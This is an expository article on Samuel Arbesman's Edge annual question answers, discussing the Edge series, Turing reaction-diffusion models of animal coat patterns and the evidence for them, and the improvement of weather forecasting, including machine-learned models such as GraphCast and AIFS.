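# Samuel Arbesman's Answers to the Edge Annual Question: Animal Patterns, Weather, Code and Long-Term Thinking

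## Arbesman's Edge answers by year, and his 2018 question

From 1998 to 2018, the New York literary agent John Brockman put the Edge annual question to scientists, writers and artists and published their short answers on his website, Edge.org. Samuel Arbesman, an American complexity scientist and writer, answered in seven of the series' last eight years. Four of his answers concern the coat patterns of animals (2012), weather forecasting (2016), computer programs that print themselves (2017) and long-term thinking (2018).

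### Arbesman and his field

A complexity scientist studies complex systems, which have many interacting parts and overall behaviour that is hard to work out from the parts alone. In his own Edge answer, *Too Much Coupling*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz (2013) imagined a hundred metronomes ticking on a rigid floor. Each keeps its own time because the vibrations of the others don't reach it. On a platform that is free to move, metronomes tend to fall into step, and a close study of one metronome would give little hint of this. The sociologist Nicholas Christakis described the general idea as "wholes have properties not present in the parts", a phrase reprinted in Edge's *Get Smarter* (2011).

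Arbesman has a bachelor's degree in biology and computing from Brandeis University and a 2008 PhD in computational biology from Cornell, according to Edge. He then held research posts at Harvard and at the Kauffman Foundation, which supports entrepreneurship. According to Lux Capital's *Samuel Arbesman*, he spent nearly eleven years as Scientist in Residence at the venture capital firm; he is now a venture partner there. He also lists on his website an adjunct professorship and a senior fellowship at Case Western Reserve University and a research fellowship at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He has written three books: *The Half-Life of Facts* (2012), on how knowledge changes; *Overcomplicated* (2016), on technology that people cannot fully understand; and *The Magic of Code*, on computer programs.

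Arbesman's first book, which bears on the 2018 question, argues that knowledge in most fields changes in a regular way, so researchers can measure the change much as physicists measure radioactive decay. Hieroglyph's *Sam Arbesman, Complex Systems Scientist* (2014) lists three things he thinks are measurable: when facts become obsolete, how fast new ones appear and how they spread. Nobody can predict which atom in a radioactive sample will decay next, but half of the atoms decay in a fixed time. Similarly, if the facts of a field have a half-life of *T* years, the share that still hold after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/*T*). With an invented half-life of 40 years, about 71% would still hold after 20 years and 25% after 80.

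The analogy with radioactive decay is looser than the formula makes it seem. Atoms decay independently, but scientific claims are often overturned together when a theory that supported them is rejected. A new instrument can also change the rate at which claims are overturned. A half-life is probably best read as an average over a field's past, and as a forecast only if the field keeps working the same way.

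Edge has updated the bylines on old answers, so they do not show what contributors were doing when they wrote. The byline on Arbesman's 2011 answer, for example, mentions *Overcomplicated*, a book that came out five years later. An undated bookseller's biography, *Samuel Arbesman*, which accompanies *The Half-Life of Facts*, is a better guide to his position around 2012. It places him at the Kauffman Foundation and at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science.

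### How the Edge question worked

Brockman traced the idea to his friend James Lee Byars, a conceptual artist. In 1968 Byars launched the "World Question Center", a one-hour programme on Belgian television. According to the Long Now Foundation, he planned to put the most sophisticated minds in one room and have them ask each other the questions they were asking themselves. Brockman ran a similar gathering, the Reality Club, from 1981 to 1996. It met in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts and investment banks, and members presented their work knowing that the others would attack it. Edge.org began in 1996 as the club's online version.

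A contributor usually suggested the question. The psychologist Laurie Santos suggested the one for 2014, and two colleagues refined it. Brockman then sent out what he called his "editorial marching orders", which Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) reproduces. Contributors were to go deeper than the news, write for one another rather than the general public, and stick to ideas, not people.

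New contributors joined by recommendation. Brockman told The Observer that he added a name when someone like Steven Pinker, Brian Eno, Martin Rees or Richard Dawkins told him to, and that he could not recall ever refusing. He called the result an "open elite". The number of responses grew from 110 in 1998 to 206 in 2017 and 264 in 2018, according to Psybertron's *The Edge of Scandal*, a blog post whose title alludes to Brockman's association with the financier Jeffrey Epstein.

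The answers were short, averaging about 740 words in 2014, when Edge published 175 essays totalling 129,000 words. A book followed each question from 2011 to 2018, but not every earlier one. In print, the 2014 essays ran from one to four pages, according to Kirkus Reviews' *This Idea Must Die*. The books did not always include every answer. Brooks (2011), in *Tools for Thinking*, counted 164 contributors to the 2011 question, while Popova (2012), in a review with the same title as the book, *This Will Make You Smarter*, counted 151 in the book.

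In 2018, a reviewer in *Books : reviews*, a reading log hosted at the University of York, rated the 2012 collection worth reading but objected that "the shortness of the articles allows no space for developing an argument". This criticism seems right, and it matters for anyone who wants to test Arbesman's answers. In 700 words, a writer can state a thesis and give examples, but has hardly any room to answer an objection or explain how they chose the examples.

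In the comments under MetaFilter's *Edge Question 2016* (2016), one reader said that contributors took "interesting" to mean whatever would best sell their own research. Another replied that this was the point, since Brockman was a literary agent and many of his contributors had popular science books to sell. Downes, a writer on education, thought that the selection favoured media icons too much over scientists. These are passing remarks, and nobody in the thread supported them with counts. Arbesman's record supports the charge of self-promotion mildly at most. His weather answer appeared in the same year as *Overcomplicated* and shares its interest in complex systems, but his answers of 2011 and 2012, just before *The Half-Life of Facts*, were on other subjects.

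### The answers of 2011 to 2018

| Year | Question (shortened) | Arbesman's answer | Book of that year's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | What scientific concept would improve everybody's cognitive toolkit? | The Copernican Principle: humans hold no special place | *This Will Make You Smarter* |
| 2012 | What is your favourite deep, elegant or beautiful explanation? | One mechanism can account for many animal coat patterns | *This Explains Everything* |
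| 2013 | What should we be worried about? | None | *What Should We Be Worried About?* |
| 2014 | What scientific idea is ready for retirement? | The idea that all science is now big science | *This Idea Must Die* |
| 2015 | What do you think about machines that think? | A short essay on that subject | *What to Think About Machines That Think* |
| 2016 | What is the most interesting recent scientific news? | Weather forecasts have become better | *Know This* |
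| 2017 | What scientific term or concept ought to be more widely known? | The quine, a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code | *This Idea Is Brilliant* |
| 2018 | What is the last question? | A question about long-term thinking | *The Last Unknowns* |

Arbesman did not answer the 2013 question. Brockman published every contributor's name with it, and Arbesman's is not on the list in Edge's *What Should We Be Worried About?* (2013).

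Copernicus recognised that the Earth has no privileged position in the solar system. Arbesman (2011), in *The Copernican Principle*, extended this to the claim that people are not in a special or favourable place of any sort. He recommended the principle as a habit of mind that removes preconceptions about ourselves. The simplest example is the Earth's mediocre place in its galaxy. The principle works best as a starting assumption. Someone who knows nothing about their position should assume it is ordinary until evidence shows otherwise.

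Arbesman's 2014 answer, *Science = Big Science*, is closer to his professional interests. In it he proposed retiring the belief that discovery now requires large teams and a great deal of money. He acknowledged the trend, since finding the Higgs boson took thousands of scientists and a vast machine, but he argued that small science survives and gave several kinds of examples.

Some examples are charming but slight. A graduate student in palaeontology looked at a fossil cast on the wall of a New York subway station and went on to refute the claim that a dinosaur was a cannibal. Two researchers worked out the possible ways to tie a necktie and published the result in *Nature*. Other examples are more important. Peter Mitchell won a Nobel Prize for biochemistry research that he did at his own small institute, partly with family money. Another Nobel Prize went to work on "split-brain" patients,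 whose surgeons had cut the connection between the brain's two hemispheres. Some of those experiments were simple enough to turn into an online game. Stanley Milgram studied "six degrees of separation" with little more than postcards. In the mid-1990s two high school students found a new solution to a problem that Euclid had solved.

His last argument is that cheap computing and free data let one scientist do work that once needed a large organisation, and that through citizen science the public can sort images of galaxies or plankton and help work out how proteins fold.

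Arbesman's examples show that small science is possible, which is strictly all he needs to retire the equation in his title, but they don't show that it is flourishing. To show that, he would need to measure what share of important results comes from small groups and whether that share is falling. His two Nobel examples date from 1978 and 1981, so they are weak evidence about the decades in which science grew biggest. Citizen science is mixed evidence, since the volunteers usually contribute small pieces to a project that a professional team has designed. The York reviewer's complaint applies here almost word for word. The essay's strongest point is the one about cheap computing and free data, because it gives a reason to expect small science to last.

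### The last question

For 2018, Brockman wrote, "After twenty years, I've run out of questions," and asked each contributor for the last question, the one for which they would be remembered. Contributors sent only a question, with no essay. Arbesman asked, "How do we best build a civilization that is galvanized by long-term thinking?"

Those thirteen words are all he wrote for the occasion, so any further reading of them is inference. Many contributors asked about matters of fact. The science historian George Dyson asked why there are no trees in the ocean, the forecaster Paul Saffo whether anyone will ever predict earthquakes, and the political scientist Margaret Levi whether humans are capable of building a moral economy. Arbesman assumed that the civilization he describes is possible and worth having, and asked for the best way to achieve it. His word "galvanized" is also unusual, because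 people often present concern for the distant future as a restraint, a reason to consume less or run fewer risks. It suggests a civilization that would draw energy from that concern. This reading rests on a single word, but it fits the tone of his other answers, which are nearly all cheerful.

Arbesman's 2018 question fit the interests of the Long Now Foundation, with which he already had a connection. The foundation writes years with five digits, 02018 for 2018, to leave room for the year 10,000, and one of its founders, Danny Hillis, has been building a clock meant to run for 10,000 years. Arbesman had spoken at the foundation's venue, The Interval, in August 2016, but about the subject of *Overcomplicated*. *Technology at the Limits of Comprehension* (Arbesman, 2016) discussed how people can live with machines they do not understand. Stewart Brand, Brian Eno and Kevin Kelly, all of the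 foundation, also sent questions in 2018, and none of them explicitly asked about long-term thinking.

Arbesman's other work suggests that new institutions could help build such a civilization. He compiles the Overedge Catalog, a list of new types of institutions for producing knowledge, and his site offers help to anyone founding one. His essays include "We need to create and foster new types of scientific organizations" and "Why Do Research Institutes Often Look the Same?" A third, "Long-term thinking in the world of software", applies the phrase from his Edge question to software. Although he did not say so in 2018, it is reasonable to infer from this work that part of his answer would be to found more kinds of research organisation and see which of them can keep to a long-term goal.

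The inference is partly reasonable. A scientist's career lasts perhaps forty years and a grant only a few, so a project that needs a century needs an organisation to continue it. But survival is a poor test of long-term thinking, since an old institution may have lasted because it guards its income well. Variety among new institutions helps only if somebody can tell, early enough to matter, which are working, and people who plan for the next century get almost no feedback on their plans.

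*The Half-Life of Facts* complicates long-term planning. With the invented half-life of 40 years, fewer than a fifth of a field's current facts would still hold after a century. A civilization that never revised plans based on current knowledge would spend most of that century acting on mistakes. If Arbesman is right about how knowledge changes, long-term thinking has to include a way of revising the plan, and the institutions he collects would have to be good at discarding outdated knowledge. He has not drawn this link in the book's main thesis or the 2018 question, but it follows from the two together.

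## 2012: One mechanism for many animal coat patterns

In 2012 the Edge question was "What is your favorite deep, elegant, or beautiful explanation?" Arbesman (2012) took the title of his answer, *How the Leopard Got His Spots*, from one of Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, comic tales about how animals came to look as they do. He wrote that Kipling's approach would need separate stories for the leopard's spots, the cow's splotches and the panther's solid colour, and more for molluscs and tropical fish. Arbesman preferred a single reaction-diffusion model, whose equations describe chemicals that react with each other while spreading at different rates. The model can produce spots and stripes, and changing the numbers in its equations, or the size and shape of the surface, turns one animal's pattern into another's.

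Arbesman credited the idea to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952), Turing asked how an embryo that starts out nearly uniform can acquire a structure. He called his hypothetical chemicals morphogens, meaning producers of form, and described his model as "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification". His examples included leaves in rings around a stem and the tentacles of *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. The paper hardly mentions coats, apart from one "dappled" pattern that he worked out by hand in a few hours. But *Beyond the Blueprint* (Krause, Painter and Headon, 2026) quotes a letter in which he told a colleague that his equations gave "very reasonable leopard skins" and, with slight changes, giraffes, zebras and cows.

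Most biologists ignored the theory for years. The mathematical biologist James Murray later made the detailed case for applying it to animal coats. According to Scientific American's *When Math Meets Nature*, he became interested when he read Kipling's leopard story to his daughter and she pressed him for the real explanation. His 1988 article *How the Leopard Gets Its Spots* opens with Kipling, proposes a single mechanism for "most if not all" coat markings and makes a prediction about tails. Arbesman's essay does all three without naming Murray.

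### How diffusion can make a pattern

Diffusion normally spreads a substance evenly. Arbesman's example is cream poured into coffee, which spreads until the whole cup is the same light brown. A single chemical will spread out evenly like this, but two chemicals together may not.

Suppose one chemical, the activator, makes more of itself and also makes a second chemical, the inhibitor, which suppresses the activator. By chance, one place has a slight excess of activator, so it produces more of both. If neither chemical moved, the inhibitor would catch up and the excess would die away. But if the inhibitor spreads much faster than the activator, much of it leaves before it can suppress the activator there, and the excess keeps growing. The inhibitor that leaves suppresses the activator in the surrounding area. Farther away, where the inhibitor is scarce again, another peak of activator can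 form.

Turing gave a small numerical example with two neighbouring cells. When each cell contains one unit of chemical X and one of chemical Y, the reactions balance. He then changed the amounts to 1.06 of X and 1.02 of Y in the first cell, and 0.94 and 0.98 in the second. Reactions in the first cell now produce X at a rate of 0.18 and Y at 0.22. Diffusion carries X out at 0.06 and Y, which crosses nine times as readily, at 0.18. The first cell therefore gains X at 0.12 and Y at 0.04, while the second loses them at the same rates, so a small accidental difference between the cells grows.

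For a continuous strip of skin, with activator *u* and inhibitor *v*, the equations are:

∂*u*/∂*t* = *D*₁ ∂²*u*/∂*x*² + *f*(*u*, *v*)

∂*v*/∂*t* = *D*₂ ∂²*v*/∂*x*² + *g*(*u*, *v*)

The left side is the speed at which a concentration changes at one place. The terms with *D*₁ and *D*₂, the diffusion rates, smooth out bumps, and *f* and *g* describe the reactions. Close to the uniform state, if *u* and *v* now stand for small departures from it, *f* is roughly *au* + *bv* and *g* is roughly *cu* + *dv*, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are constants. Maini and Woolley, in *The Turing Model for Biological Pattern Formation*, derive the conditions for a pattern to appear:

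*a* + *d* < 0 and *ad* − *bc* > 0

*D*₂*a* + *D*₁*d* > 2√(*D*₁*D*₂(*ad* − *bc*))

If the top line holds, the uniform state is stable without diffusion, and if the bottom line also holds, diffusion makes it unstable. The two diffusion rates must differ, because if they were equal, the bottom line would require *a* + *d* to be positive, which contradicts the top line.

In an invented example, *u* changes at the rate *u* − *v* and *v* at the rate 3*u* − 2*v*. Then *a* + *d* is −1 and *ad* − *bc* is 1, so the uniform state is stable without diffusion. If both chemicals diffuse at rate 1, *D*₂*a* + *D*₁*d* is −1, which is below the threshold of 2, so no pattern forms. If the inhibitor's diffusion rate rises to 10, the sum is 8, which exceeds the new threshold of about 6.3, and a pattern starts to grow.

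The same algebra gives the pattern's scale. A wave of length *L* grows if 10*k*⁴ − 8*k*² + 1 is negative, where *k* = 2π/*L*. Waves between about 7.8 and 16 units long meet this condition, and the fastest-growing one is about 10.8 units long. Diffusion flattens shorter waves, and in longer ones the inhibitor cannot spread far enough from the peaks.

This calculation predicts the spacing of a pattern but, on a large surface, not whether the pattern will be spots or stripes. That depends on how the reactions behave once the departures are no longer small. In one model that Maini and Woolley describe, quadratic terms in the reactions favour spots and cubic terms favour stripes.

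### Spotted bodies and striped tails

Arbesman predicts that a spotted animal can have a striped tail, but "a striped animal will never have a spotted tail". The worked example explains this prediction.

The tail can be treated as a cylinder 6 units around. A wave that runs around it has to join up with itself, so its length must be 6 units, or 3, or 2, and so on. These lengths are all below 7.8 units, so the waves die out, as do slanting waves, which are shorter still. The concentrations can then vary only along the tail, which gives rings. A body 60 units around has room for waves in every direction, so the same chemicals reacting and spreading at the same rates can produce spots on the body and rings on the tail. On a tail that tapers, spots can give way to rings where the circumference drops below 7.8 units.

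Murray checked this against what anatomists knew about the embryos of four species. The leopard's tail before birth is short and sharply tapered, and the adult's tail is spotted almost to the tip. The genet, a slender catlike animal, has a thin embryonic tail of even width, and the adult's tail is ringed along its whole length. Cheetahs and jaguars have partly ringed tails. The match is good, and the embryos' shapes are evidence independent of the coats, but Murray tested only four species and chose them himself.

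The claim about striped animals needs more support. It follows easily if the body is striped because it is too narrow for spots, since the tail is narrower still, but narrowness is a poor explanation for most striped bodies. In the example, such a body would be less than 7.8 units around and its stripes at least 7.8 units apart, so the gap between stripes would be greater than the animal's girth. Other reaction rates would change the numbers, but the gap would still be greater than the girth. No zebra or tiger has stripes that far apart. Murray allowed that later growth may distort a pattern, but a zebra's trunk would have to thicken many times more than it lengthened.

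The reactions themselves probably favour stripes in these animals, and something else aligns them. *How the zebra got its stripes* (2023) mentions the narrow-tail argument and then points to several other mechanisms that can orient a pattern. Arbesman's rule can still hold if the tail has the same chemistry as the body, because reactions that favour stripes should favour them on the tail too. But Turing's equations don't require the chemistry to be the same. *Developmental genetics of color pattern establishment in cats* (Kaelin, McGowan and Barsh, 2021) describes a gene variant in domestic cats called *Ticked*, one copy of which hides the tabby markings everywhere except on the legs and tail. This shows that a single gene can affect the body and the tail differently, although it does not produce a spotted tail on a striped cat.

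Plus Magazine's *And how the zebra its stripes and the giraffe its patches?* (2019) repeats the rule without exceptions. The rule may well hold for mammals, the only animals Murray wrote about, but Arbesman extended the theory to tropical fish, and it fails for at least one of them. The oriental sweetlips, a reef fish, has black stripes along its body and black spots on its yellow tail fin. This doesn't contradict Murray's argument, which applies to tapering cylinders and not to flat fins, but it does count against "never".

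Arbesman also wrote that the model produces giraffe-like patterns at one surface size and those of Holstein cows at another. In Murray's simulations, very small surfaces stay plain, medium-sized ones have patterns, and very large ones have patterns so fine that they look plain again. He compared these with the mouse, the leopard and the elephant. The relevant size is that of the embryo when the pattern forms, and Murray assumed that reaction and diffusion rates are roughly similar across species. Because a tiger is big and striped, Scientific American's *Alan Turing's Lost Work Could Reveal How Tigers Got Their Stripes* infers that its pattern forms while the embryo is still very small. This reasoning infers the timing from the coat, so unless somebody measures the timing separately, almost any coat can be made to fit the theory.

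### Tests in fish and cats

For a long time, the evidence was that computer simulations produced patterns that looked like a leopard's coat. Research on fruit flies showed that such a resemblance proves little. Early fly embryos have very regular stripes of gene activity, and in *Patterning, From Conifers to Consciousness*, Lacalli (2022) recalls taking them as strong circumstantial evidence for a mechanism like Turing's. Geneticists then found that the embryo uses existing chemical gradients to place its stripes.

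A better test is to damage a pattern and watch what happens. The zebrafish, a small aquarium fish with black and yellow stripes, can regrow its pigment cells as an adult. *Studies of Turing pattern formation in zebrafish skin* (Kondo, Watanabe and Miyazawa, 2021) reviews experiments that use this ability. In one, researchers used a laser to destroy the black cells in two stripes. Over about three weeks, the stripe below moved into the empty space and the normal spacing returned, as it did in a simulation of Turing's model. In another, researchers killed the pigment cells and let them grow back. The tail fin regained stripes with the old spacing, but they formed a maze with no consistent direction. If the skin held a fixed map of where each stripe belongs, the stripes should have returned to their original positions.

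A further laser experiment tested how the cells affect each other. Black and yellow cells kill each other when they are close together, but black cells also depend on yellow cells farther away. When the researchers cleared all the yellow cells from a large area, black cells died too. Mathematically, these interactions amount to activation at short range and inhibition at long range, as in Turing's model.

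But hardly anything diffuses, because the cells interact through projections. The yellow cells signal to nearby black cells through short projections, and the black cells reach distant yellow cells through long ones. Kondo and colleagues conclude that this is not, strictly speaking, a reaction-diffusion system, though the two projection lengths play the same mathematical role as two diffusion rates. Arbesman's equations are therefore still close to correct for the best-studied animal pattern, although his coffee cup doesn't describe how it forms.

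A growing angelfish adds new stripes as the gaps between the old ones widen, according to Discover's *Spots plus spots equals maze*, but a mammal such as a cat has markings that are fixed before birth and then mostly just enlarge. To study how these markings form, Kaelin and colleagues collected embryos from more than 200 litters at clinics that neuter feral cats. The embryo's outer skin divides into thick and thin regions before hair follicles appear and before pigment cells enter it. The researchers mapped these regions from thin slices. The columns of thick skin were narrow in embryos with the genes for narrow "mackerel" stripes and broader in those with the genes for "blotched" whorls.

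Earlier still, the gene *Dkk4* becomes active where the skin will thicken. Its protein blocks Wnt signalling, a system that cells use to control development. According to earlier work that the team relied on, the molecules that promote Wnt signalling there act within a cell or close to it, while *Dkk4*'s protein travels farther. Turing's model requires this difference in range. The team also traced *Ticked* to mutations in *Dkk4*, and cats with two copies of the variant have no tabby markings. Of the molecules identified so far in mammal coats, *Dkk4*'s protein comes closest to being the inhibitor in Turing's model.

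The cat family also gives some support to Arbesman's idea of a single mechanism. Mutations in *Taqpep*, the gene that separates mackerel from blotched tabbies, alter the coats of cheetahs and tigers in a strikingly similar way, according to *High frequency of an otherwise rare phenotype*. His panther example is weaker. Black panthers are leopards or jaguars whose spots remain faintly visible under the dark pigment, so they differ in how the hair is coloured rather than in the pattern.

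Leopards and jaguars are harder to explain, because their cubs have plain spots and the adults have rosettes. Spreng (2017), in *The Turing Mechanism*, summarises a two-stage model published by Liu, Liaw and Maini in 2006. A Turing model first produces the cub's spots, and the modellers then change three of its parameters in sequence until the spots turn into rosettes. They acknowledged that a good match does not prove the mechanism. *The phenomenon of growing surface interference explains the rosette pattern of jaguar* (2017) gives another explanation, in which the skin grows quickly relative to the speed at which the pattern forms. The two models produce the same rosettes, and both are hard to reconcile with the finding that a cat's hair follicles keep their identity as it grows. No one has settled the question with an experiment on a leopard.

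In 2023 the engineer Ankur Gupta and his collaborators extended Turing's theory with a process in which diffusing particles drag others along, as soap draws dirt out of cloth. According to Vet Candy's *How animals get their spots, and why they are beautifully imperfect* (2025), this gave the simulated hexagons of the ornate boxfish sharper outlines, but every hexagon came out the same size, unlike those on real fish. Gupta later tried to reproduce the flaws in real patterns using simulations.

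Krause and colleagues, writing in November 2026, give the most useful assessment of how much this evidence proves. They count cat markings, hair, fingerprints and digits among the promising cases, but find that in many such cases researchers have not demonstrated all the interactions, or a proposed activator or inhibitor is unnecessary in the living animal. They also warn that modellers can fit even a simple reaction-diffusion model to almost any pattern, and to the results of experiments that disturb it. This makes the match between the sliding zebrafish stripes and the simulation weaker evidence, but has less effect on the experiments that directly identified which cells help or harm each other at which distance.

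The York reviewer who found the Edge essays too short to develop an argument also noted that the real biology is more complicated than Arbesman's answer. The reviewer is right about the mechanism. Zebrafish use cell projections to form their patterns, and the striped chicks of quail and their relatives first position their bands with cues from deeper tissue, as *Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development* reports. *Extending the mathematical palette for developmental pattern formation* (2017) gives the Dalmatian's coat as an example of a pattern that Turing's original model cannot reproduce. The "single unified theory" holds only in a more abstract form, in which many patterns arise when something, not necessarily a chemical, promotes itself nearby and suppresses itself farther away. Even then, Krause and colleagues point out that such an arrangement is neither necessary nor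 sufficient for a regular pattern.

### What Arbesman found elegant

Arbesman likes explanations that replace many stories with a few lines of mathematics, especially if they also rule something out. The tail prediction is the best part of the essay for that reason. A model that could produce any coat would explain very little, and he saw that the equations were interesting partly because of the patterns they rule out. He was less interested in how anyone would test them. Murray ended his article by warning that explaining many features of coats does not make a theory right, and that "only experimental observation can confirm the theory". Arbesman kept the prediction and declared that it matches "exactly what we see", but left out the warning. The laser experiments on zebrafish were available to him by 2012 and would have made a stronger argument than the tails.

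He was also too quick to dismiss Kipling. The equations describe how a pattern could form, but not why spotted leopards did better than unspotted ones. As Chemistry World points out, the Darwinian account based on camouflage can explain why a marking spread, but not how an embryo makes it. A complete explanation of the leopard's spots needs both accounts, and the part about camouflage will differ from animal to animal.

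Lacalli contrasts "elegant" patterns, which a few equations can describe, with "inelegant" ones like the fruit fly's stripes, which require a long list of molecules and their interactions. Evolution assembled that system piece by piece, so the stripes need an explanation specific to flies.

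## 2016: What better weather forecasts say about complex systems

In 2016, Edge asked for the most interesting recent scientific news. The physicist Paul Davies chose the search for gravitational waves, which seemed close to success. Arbesman chose weather forecasts, which had become good "almost without anyone noticing." Faster computers, better algorithms and more data had improved forecasts for several days ahead by about a day per decade.

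He thought this mattered partly because transport, farming and disaster planning depend on the weather, but mainly because of what it suggests about complex systems in general. If steady work can make something as complicated as the weather predictable, other problems that look permanently unsolvable may be solvable too. He advised readers to "never say never when it comes to complete intractability", though he was "hesitant to extrapolate" to living organisms or entire ecosystems, which may be much more complex, and he accepted that people may never fully handle such systems.

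The phrase "quiet revolution" in his answer comes from a review in *Nature*, *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015). Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, two of whom worked at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reported that a six-day forecast had become as accurate as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. They measured forecast skill by comparing predicted and actual pressure patterns about 5 kilometres up, giving credit only for predicting departures from the seasonal average. Skill measured this way had risen for more than three decades. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere used to be clearly worse than those for the Northern Hemisphere, but they caught up around 1999, when forecasters learned to make full use of satellite data.

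Bauer and colleagues mainly credit three advances: better descriptions of physical processes too small for the computer to calculate directly, running many forecasts at once, and better estimates of the weather at the start of each forecast. Arbesman's opening list leaves out the physics, although he later mentions "scientific and modeling innovations".

### From observations to a forecast

Numerical weather prediction means solving the equations of atmospheric physics on a computer, starting from current observations. Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed the idea at the turn of the twentieth century, before there were computers. Researchers in Princeton first tried it on an electronic computer in 1950, forecasting weather that had already happened, and a group in Stockholm made the first real-time forecasts in 1954.

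A global forecast now draws on roughly ten million observations a day. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) lists satellites, weather stations and aircraft among the sources. The observations contain errors and leave large gaps, so forecasters combine them with a short forecast from a few hours earlier, a step called data assimilation. Suppose the earlier forecast gives 10°C for a town, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 12°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. The best estimate weights each value by one over the square of its error, so the thermometer counts four times as much as the forecast and the estimate is 11.6°C. Weather centres make this kind of estimate for the whole atmosphere at once, and the result also has to be physically consistent.

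The computer then calculates how this starting state will change. Its equations describe how air moves on a rotating planet and how mass, heat and pressure are related. They have no exact solution, so the computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and moves forward in short time steps. ECMWF's most detailed global model in 2015 had two million columns of air and a grid spacing of 16 kilometres. It made a ten-day forecast in 1,440 steps, each covering ten minutes of weather. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than the grid spacing, so modellers add formulas for their average effect.

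Finally, the centre runs the model many times, with slightly different starting conditions and slightly altered physics, to produce an ensemble of forecasts. If 35 of 50 runs show rain in a city, the chance of rain there is about 70%. If the runs disagree widely, forecasters know not to rely on any one of them.

### The limit set by chaos

Small errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow. Suppose they double every 1.5 days, so that an initial error *E* becomes *E* × 2^(*t*/1.5) after *t* days, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error passes a certain size. Halving *E* keeps the forecast useful for another 1.5 days. Gaining ten days takes 6.7 halvings, or about a hundredfold reduction. Even gaining the one day per decade that Arbesman celebrated would require forecasters to cut the starting error by 37% every ten years, if they had a perfect model and no other way to improve.

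This calculation sets no limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, because each halving gains another 1.5 days. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the atmosphere each halving gains less than the one before, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to the large systems. If the first halving gained 1.5 days, the second 0.75 and so on, all possible halvings together would gain only three days.

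*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report, which relied on an early model whose errors doubled every five days. The newer estimates it summarises are only a little longer. Cutting starting errors to a tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In detailed simulations that assume a perfect model, errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

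Their own experiment seems to go far beyond this. They took GraphCast, a model trained on past weather, and searched for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecast of weather already on record. Over 732 start dates and times in 2020, the error after ten days fell by 86% on average. In a smaller set of 61 cases, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search requires knowing the outcome. When the researchers fed the same starting conditions into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%. Much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's faults.

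### Forecasts without the equations

In his answer, Arbesman does not mention machine-learned weather models such as GraphCast, which learn from past weather data how the atmosphere changes instead of solving the physical equations. The data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. In training, the model predicts the weather a few hours after some past moment, and an algorithm compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can forecast six hours ahead. Feeding its output back in extends the forecast to twelve hours, then eighteen, and so on.

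Google DeepMind's GraphCast has 36.7 million of these adjustable numbers and learned from 39 years of data. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) compared the model with ECMWF's best single forecast on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The model was more accurate on 90% of them. It made a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, while ECMWF's forecast took around an hour. Training the model took about four weeks on 32 chips.

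GraphCast's forecasts became blurry at longer range because it was trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this best is the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the average is a weak smear over both tracks. DeepMind's next model, GenCast, avoids this by starting each step from random noise and refining it into one plausible state of the weather. Different noise gives a different forecast, so GenCast can produce an ensemble. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *GenCast* that it beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets and took eight minutes to produce each 15-day forecast. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that a later DeepMind method, FGN, matched or beat GenCast on 91% of targets when both had the same size and time step, with an average gain of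 2.7%.

ECMWF put its own machine-learned weather model, AIFS, into daily service in 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) dates the first version, which makes a single forecast, to 25 February. An ensemble of 51 forecasts followed on 1 July. According to ECMWF (2025), it produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics-based system, uses about a thousandth of the energy, and is up to 20% better on measures that include surface temperature. An upgrade went live on 12 May 2026, and ECMWF then stopped running GraphCast and other experimental models. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

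Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report that the physics-based ensemble is still better than AIFS at forecasting wind near the ground. AIFS also forecast traces of rain in deserts where none fell. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres of rain on the southern Alps in a day in April 2025, both ensembles forecast too little rain, but AIFS underestimated it by more, probably in part because its grid is coarser. Two weeks later, AIFS forecast the temperatures in a French heatwave more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did.

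AIFS still takes its starting conditions from physics-based data assimilation, which caused trouble in 2026 when ECMWF was about to change how it estimates the current weather. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the first version's surface temperature errors were up to 20% larger in tests with the new estimates. More training on the new kind of data removed nearly all the problem. ECMWF is also testing a system that forecasts directly from observations, without data assimilation.

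### Record-breaking weather

GraphCast and two similar models learn from past weather, so one might expect them to fail when the weather does something new. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that these models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind would break records, and by how much, and that ECMWF's physics-based forecast did better.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison was unfair. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the local record is 41°C. A model that forecasts the average will predict 40°C and miss the record every time it is broken, even though 40°C is the correct average. A single physics-based run follows one possible outcome, so it will predict 42°C on about half of the days when the record is broken. It will also raise false alarms on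 many other days, but a test that looks only at record-breaking days won't count those.

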